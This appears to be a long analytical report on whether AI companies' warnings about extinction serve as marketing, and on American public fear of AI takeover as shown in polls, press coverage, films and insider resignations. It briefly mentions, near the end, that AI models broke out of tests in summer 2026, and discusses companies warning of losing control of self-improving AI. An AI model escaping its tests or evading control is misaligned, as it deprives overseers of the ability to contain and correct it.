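The timing of the companies' warnings looks like better evidence for the critics. Anthropic announced a $65 billion funding round on 28 May and sent the SEC a confidential draft filing on 1 June. On 4 June it published a paper that made it the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to pause development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The following Monday, OpenAI called for an international body that could slow the most advanced work, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) notes that both companies also released their most powerful models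 yet and filed to go public within the same fortnight.

The coincidence is less striking because warnings would often fall near a funding round by chance. Anthropic announced private rounds in September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, roughly one every four months. Suppose a critic treats any warning within a month before or after a round as suspicious. Those windows cover two months in every four, so about half of all warnings would qualify even if executives chose the dates at random. Companies also spend months preparing a public offering, so almost any warning Anthropic gave in 2026 would have seemed aimed at investors.

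The content of the companies' statements is more informative than their timing. Parts of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* read like a sales brochure, with figures that would appeal to a customer deciding whether to buy Claude. It reports that the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a test of making a training program run faster, Claude's average speedup had risen from about threefold to about 52-fold in a year.

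Anthropic also included caveats that marketing material would leave out. It wrote that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, and that results from an impressive experiment in which AI agents did safety research had not transferred cleanly to full-sized models. In a footnote, it added that when researchers had already chosen a good next step, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20 per cent of the time.

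In the paper's main promise, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front. That is a reasonable view of a race in which no company gains by holding back alone. It also means the promise requires nothing of Anthropic for now, because nobody has built a system for checking whether other developers have slowed down. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The company said it would research verification, and its spending on that research will be a better test of its commitment than the promise.

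OpenAI's paper, by Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows the same conflict more openly. They wanted the world to be able to slow development when necessary, yet one of OpenAI's three main goals was to build an automated AI researcher. They said commercial and national competition was "hard to escape". In September Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, while the company published an account of how AI was speeding up its research (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Competition can explain this behaviour even if everyone was sincere, but the warnings did not change the goal.

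### Fear of replacement and fear of takeover

Share prices fell sharply in February 2026 amid fear of what AI would do to jobs and profits, not fear of machines seizing power. American software and services shares lost 20 per cent in less than a month, according to *Time to deflate the artificial intelligence doom bubble*, a column in The Star by Jamie McGeever of Reuters. McGeever blames a series of viral essays. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published "Something Big Is Happening" on 9 February, and his post about it drew 85 million views. Two weeks later the research firm Citrini imagined an economic crisis in 2028, in which millions of office workers lose their jobs and stop spending. An optimistic reply by the investor Michael Bloch drew only 1.1 million views and had little visible effect on prices.

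Software shares were already dropping in the first days of February, after Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work, so the essays cannot have started the fall, though they probably made the alarm worse. Investors had reason to sell, since a business that can get Claude to do a job may cancel the software it used for that job.

The fall hurt companies whose products AI might replace but did no obvious harm to those selling AI. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month, at a valuation of $380 billion. This fits Olson's argument that the threat of job loss advertises AI better than the threat of extinction. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the threat of job losses works as advertising, but poor evidence that the threat of takeover does.

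### Whether the language softened

If talk of takeover puts customers off, a company about to sell shares should do less of it. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), which appeared on a marketing firm's website in June, predicted this. It repeats Cal Newport's claim that some investors had privately asked founders to stop terrifying the customers they needed. The claim is second-hand and without names, so it deserves little weight by itself.

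Anthropic's filing partly supports the prediction. Mowshowitz found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as a routine problem, and played the danger down "quite a lot". In June Anthropic had written that misalignment might grow "until we lose control" of AI systems, but by October it was writing that "concerns have been raised".

The phrase about existential risks was in the draft that Reuters saw in September, and Anthropic kept it in the public version. Risks took up just under a third of the pages in both. Dario Amodei raised the subject again when he rang the opening bell at the Nasdaq on 19 November, promising to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that AI systems were safe and would remain under human control. Anthropic had already sold its shares by then. Its leaders still cared about the price, but if they had regarded fear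 purely as a way to raise money, they could have talked about something else that morning.

### Who pays for and against rules

Much of the campaign money has gone to opposing strict AI laws, which would not be expected if AI companies were using fear to obtain rules that hurt smaller rivals. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, raised $125 million in 2025, with large contributions from Marc Andreessen's investment firm and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on.

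Anthropic's record on particular laws is mixed. Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. However, after getting many of the changes it asked for to SB 1047, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Amodei also argued publicly against a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

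By June 2026 Anthropic wanted stricter rules than California's. It proposed that developers of the most capable models be required to test them for catastrophic risks, publish the results, and answer to a government agency with the power to act (Anthropic, 2026). These duties would fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest competitors, but they could still help Anthropic if it already does most of what they require and its rivals do not. A company that thought the precautions necessary would propose much the same rules, so one cannot infer Anthropic's motives from the proposal.

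OpenAI is more open to a different charge, that its leaders talk about the distant future to avoid binding rules now. Fortune (2026) reported that critics called the policy ideas for an age of superintelligence that the company published in April 2026 a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI has also said it will work with other companies on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Brockman's donations partly support the charge, although he gave the money personally and the company has also asked for mandatory rules. The spending as a whole suggests that fear divides the industry over regulation more than it unites it behind rules that would suit everyone in it.

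Some people in the industry think fear costs them money. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, complained on the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026 that constant talk of the end of the world was scaring people away from investing in AI, including investment that would make it safer. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, so he has an obvious reason to want people less afraid. Still, his complaint weakens the claim that the whole industry profits from fear. Such talk did not deter Nvidia itself, which was one of the seven companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately ten months later.

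### Present harms and the pressure to hurry

Anthropic's prospectus is a small test of the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Chakravorti, working with the charity Oxfam, keeps a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. The register includes people in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection program and Kenyan workers who had to label disturbing material. The prospectus covers job losses and the concentration of power, but Chakravorti found only one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of people losing skills as a result.

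Anthropic's prospectus also gives extinction very little space, so extinction did not crowd these harms out. They are missing because a prospectus deals with costs to shareholders, and shareholders have not had to pay when a doctor's skills fade. The filing therefore does not support the distraction argument, though talk of extinction might still affect which issues get attention from newspapers and legislators.

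The claim that companies use competition to hurry people along has much better support. Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was part of staying at the frontier. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Four months earlier, it had described the same process as a possible way for people to lose control. The safety campaigner Max Tegmark accuses its leaders of warning about this process in public while boasting of it to investors as a "competitive advantage".

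Anthropic defends itself in the document that sets out Claude's principles, which Lansing quotes. The company argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", careful developers should be in the lead. The "if" matters because the company also wrote in June that AI able to build its own successors was "not inevitable". A company that considered its product perfectly safe could still warn investors about its rivals in this way, so the pressure to hurry comes from fear of competitors and doesn't require fear of machines.

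### Warnings that cost money

Some of Anthropic's positions have hurt the company. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after it refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that the company expects the dispute may cause it "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. Anthropic also told investors that its views on safety might bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It has no plans to change its behaviour, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), which quotes Axios.

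The warnings attracted opponents on both sides. David Sacks, who had accused the company of fear-mongering a year earlier, said in September that the share offering "must be paused" while someone investigated a departing researcher's claims. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei asking for greater scrutiny of the risks before the public bought shares. An executive who raised fears only to make money would probably have stopped by then. The dispute with the government is weaker evidence about takeover fears, because it concerned surveillance and weapons, which are mostly questions of what people do with AI.

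Anthropic's spending suggests a more limited commitment. The company has said that safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research computing in a sample week in July, but it did not tell investors how much money it spends on safety. The figure leaves out safety researchers' time, and some safety work needs little computing. Even so, it is a small share for a company whose chief executive, according to Nolan, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. In September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its development, and ten days later Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. OpenAI's pauses in training were more costly, though short.

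Resignations are easier to interpret, because the person gives something up and the company gains nothing. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic ten weeks before its shares began trading, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating competitors than about safety, as Fortune (2026) reported. He may have had few shares to lose after four months there, since technology companies commonly make new staff wait a year for their first ones. Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It had to answer a charge of recklessness in any case, but it plainly did not treat his alarm as free publicity. Coxon's departure is good evidence that some people who build AI are truly afraid of it, but it also counts against the idea that this fear determines what their employers do.

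Amodei's promise at Nasdaq will be easier to judge than most such statements. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them if they delay a model. Holding back a finished model for several months while OpenAI sold a better one would be strong evidence of sincerity. If Anthropic instead matches every rival's release, Amodei will not be able to say that the new shareholders forced him to.

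## What the public fears and where the fear comes from

Investors bought shares in a company that had warned them about threats to humanity, but most Americans say such threats worry them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Slightly more than half of this group were very concerned, and the rest were somewhat concerned.

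*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) quotes the poll question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The three in four Americans who said they were concerned do not necessarily expect a takeover, since someone who thinks the chance is small could still sensibly answer "very concerned". The question also covers people who use AI as a weapon. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. The 33 per cent figure is probably the poll's closest measure of fear of a takeover.

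### How the wording changes the answer

In early April 2023, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Eleven days later, the research group Rethink Priorities asked how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction. Reuters asked a looser question about risks to humanity in a poll that May, summarised in Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll for the magazine *The Argument* that was again about likelihood.

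| Poll | People asked | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
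| Reuters/Ipsos, in Slashdot, May 2023 | US adults | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% |
| *The Argument*, in Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The two polls from April 2023 are the best to compare, because opinion is unlikely to have changed much in eleven days. If their samples were similar, more than half of the people who said they were concerned did not think extinction was even moderately likely within fifty years.

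Journalists describe poll results in their own words, which can overstate the public's fear. In mid-September 2026, several outlets covered what appears to be a single Politico poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described about two-thirds of respondents as seeing a moderate risk. Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), called this fear, and Landymore's (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, called it terror, although a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified of it.

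Poll results also depend on the answers offered. In 2025 Gallup had people choose whether AI was the latest in a long line of useful technologies or something very different that threatens humans and society, and 49 per cent chose each answer.

Roser compared five surveys from 2026 about AI in general, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. Each questioned between 1,320 and 3,488 adults and found more people negative than positive. The size of the gap depended on whether people could give a middle answer. Pew offered one in June, and 37 per cent chose it, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The gap was much smaller when Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, with 55 per cent saying more harm and 34 per cent more good.

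Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random and left out online panels that anyone can join, which can badly exaggerate how common rare opinions are. In one such panel, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 per cent in Pew's randomly recruited panel. Anyone can join YouGov's panel, so its figures are more useful for tracking change over time than for estimating how many people are afraid.

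### How extinction ranks against other worries

Many more Americans worry about technology's ordinary harms than about extinction. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 41 per cent were concerned that some technology would end the human race, but 84 per cent were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83 per cent about its effect on privacy. When YouGov asked in 2023 about several possible causes of extinction, 70 per cent thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 62 per cent thought an act of God was, compared with 44 per cent for AI.

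Most people think AI is more likely to cause job losses than extinction. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey reported by Semafor, nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. They are less worried about their own jobs. In a late 2024 survey described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 72 per cent were not concerned that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

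In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, eight in ten adults wanted the government to make a priority of keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Wanting AI kept under control is not quite the same as fearing that it will escape, since most people would also want nuclear power stations kept under control.

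Few voters treat the fear as a political priority. In the poll for *The Argument*, 27 per cent thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain calculates that a quarter of voters held the belief without ranking AI that high, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. The headline's "don't care" is harsh, because some may have thought extinction was far off or doubted that any politician could prevent it. Others may have given the pollster an answer they had hardly thought about.

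People in most other countries feel more positive about AI. Gallup found more positive than negative feeling in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Both surveys measured feelings about AI as a whole, so they give little indication of how many people outside the United States fear a takeover.

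### Newspaper coverage and polls since 1986

Polls on AI are mostly recent, so Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied newspaper coverage instead. They collected more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

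Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. Fast and Horvitz found a similar trend in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015.

The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern if just one of the three workers saw it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Such errors would blur a trend more than create one, so the rise is probably real, but its exact size is doubtful.

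Two of the articles they quote suggest that the newspaper's reporters were increasingly writing about loss of control because prominent people had started talking about it. One, from 2009, reported that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control, at a meeting Horvitz had helped to organise. Another, from 2015, discussed the worries of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The link between AI and science fiction in the newspaper's coverage had peaked much earlier, in the early 1990s.

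*Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution* (Abbonato, 2024) tracked Twitter posts in six European countries from 2006 to 2019 and found that opinion moved from neutral towards clear support or clear opposition. It grouped AI with blockchain, cloud computing and other technologies, so it provides little evidence about the fear of a machine takeover.

YouGov's question about AI ending the human race gives a better measure of change over time. Concern fell from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 43 per cent that November, when YouGov asked 1,989 adults. A late-2024 survey of 1,110 adults, reported by MarketingProfs, used the same wording and found 36 per cent concerned. By 2026 concern had risen again among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 per cent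 in 2023, and 44 per cent of conservatives, down from 45.

According to Gallup, public attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 in one year. Pew's figures show a longer decline. In 2021, about two people were concerned about AI for every one who was excited, and by 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. But Pew's 2021 question described AI as programs that recognise speech or pictures, which sounds much less threatening than what people had in mind five years later.

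### Films and stories

Stories are the most obvious source of the fear, since people were telling them long before anyone could build such machines. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, sorted the common stories into four hopes, each paired with a fear. *Minding the gap(s)* (Sartori and Bocca, 2022) lists the pairs. AI might help people live for ever or make them less human. It might free them from work or leave them with no purpose. It might satisfy every desire or make people prefer machines to one another. It might give a country power over its enemies or rise up against everyone.

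In "Scary Robots" (2019), Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal put these eight stories to a nationally representative sample of just over a thousand people in Britain. Stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only two of the eight, AI making life easier and AI extending life, caused more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Many felt they had no influence over how AI developed. Some blamed the power of companies or governments, while others gave versions of technological determinism as the reason.

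The survey shows that the British public knew and disliked the takeover story, but not that the story caused their anxiety. Experiments and other studies of films give mixed results. In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but that reminding people of such films had little effect overall. Anxious people may also choose different films than calm people do. In a 2016 study of older adults, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues found that those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots, perhaps because many film robots are likeable.

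Fiction is a poor explanation for the recent rise in concern about extinction, because films about hostile machines were as familiar in 2024, when concern was low, as in 2026. These films probably influence what people picture when a pollster mentions AI and human survival, which would help explain why so many have an answer ready.

### People who use AI

Familiarity with AI does not seem to reassure people. In 2023, YouGov found that 63 per cent of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found more fear for the future in wealthy countries where many people use AI daily. But frequent users may differ from other people in many ways, including how much news about AI they read, and wealthy countries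 differ from poor ones in many ways besides AI use.

Uğur and Dursun (2025) measured several kinds of fear separately in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*. They surveyed 1,151 adults in Turkey between July and October 2024 through mailing lists, social media and printed forms, so the sample was not random. Respondents rated their agreement with 63 statements from 1 to 5. Three of these measured "cybernetic revolt fear", including one that AI may one day act against human control. Their average was 3.03, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale and slightly above the 2.88 for fear of losing jobs to AI.

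People who used AI scored slightly higher on general anxiety about it (3.82) than people who did not (3.60), but AI use did not predict anxiety once Uğur and Dursun controlled for age, sex, marital status and employment. Users and non-users did not differ reliably in their fear of revolt. People who had used AI for at least six years feared revolt more than beginners did, but there were only 55 of them, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

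Uğur and Dursun also report that "sociotechnical blindness" was one of the two strongest predictors of anxiety about AI. This finding has no bearing on Johnson and Verdicchio's theory that the fear comes partly from people forgetting the humans behind the machines, because the Turkish questionnaire measured something else. Its sample statement was "People often overlook the societal consequences of AI", and someone who agrees with that is saying that other people are blind. The result shows that anxious people think society is being careless.

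The timing also makes it hard to attribute the fear to people's experience of using AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys, found that concern about extinction fell between 2023 and 2024, even though use of AI had been rising steadily. People may have reacted to what AI could do by 2026 rather than to using it, but none of these surveys included a question about this.

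### What warnings do to the people who read them

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the effect of warnings about AI, mainly to check the critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. In three online experiments, published in 2025 with 10,800 participants in all, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then asked how concerned people were about different dangers.

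Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them considerably more. This is the best evidence available on the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from immediate harms, and it counts against that claim. It does not fully refute it, because most critics are at least as worried about legislators and newspapers as about individual readers, and legislatures have more trouble dealing with two issues at once than individuals do.

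The experiments also show that warnings can cause fear, at least for a few minutes after someone reads them. It is less clear whether company warnings caused the rise in concern that the polls show. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, but concern drifted downwards for the next year and a half. Landymore's article suggests that most Americans are accepting what AI leaders say about their technology, but in September 2026 only 24 per cent told Quinnipiac University Poll that they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

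Distrust could work in the companies' critics' favour, because it gives people a reason to listen to someone who has left one.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September 2026 and accused it of recklessness, he was repeating what better-known people had already said. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the response with those to earlier resignations. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, posted a very similar complaint when he left in May 2024, and it drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and his warning drew about 1 million views within two days.

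Several things helped it spread. Anthropic colleagues publicly backed Coxon, including Evan Hubinger, who said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, and Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to support ways of pacing AI development. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and politicians in Britain were proposing a treaty and a ban.

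Lichtenberg thinks the public was also readier to listen because it had turned against data centres. A majority came to oppose them in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. By September, 77 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. People angry about their electricity bills may be more willing to hear bad news about the companies responsible, even though the bills give them no particular reason to believe that machines will take over.

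His other explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. Lichtenberg writes at one point of "over 100 million accounts", but X counts views, not people, and one person can view a post many times.

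Coxon got politicians' attention, but it is harder to tell whether he changed many minds. Quinnipiac found 55 per cent of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI in March and 53 per cent in September, so the warning had no visible effect on that opinion. Its question about human survival has no comparable earlier figure. In an older Quinnipiac poll, described in The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, 54 per cent thought AI would threaten humanity and 31 per cent thought it would help, but choosing between those two answers is a different question. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), about a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, does suggest that opinion was changing that month.

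### Why concern rose by 2026

Insiders' warnings explain the recent rise in concern better than fiction does, because the warnings changed while the stories stayed the same. An experiment also supports the role of warnings, while no experiment supports the role of people's experience of AI. But warnings cannot be the whole explanation, because Leike's came in 2024, when concern was falling, and the public had begun to sour on AI by May 2026, four months before Coxon resigned. Most likely, people first turned against AI for ordinary reasons, such as jobs and electricity prices, and so took warnings about survival more seriously when they came. This is an inference from timing, and confirming it would require polling the same people more than once.

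It is also hard to separate the effect of insiders' warnings from that of companies' warnings. Coxon, Hubinger and Dario Amodei have all worked for Anthropic, and a person who read all three in the same week could not easily say whose warning had frightened them. AI models had also broken out of tests that summer, and many of the warnings were about those incidents, so the effect of the warnings is hard to separate from the effect of the events themselves.

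The political split is the hardest thing to explain. Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals and not at all among conservatives, although both groups had access to the same films, chatbots and resignation letters. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may have reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents. If so, some Americans judge the danger of AI partly by which politicians are worried about it.
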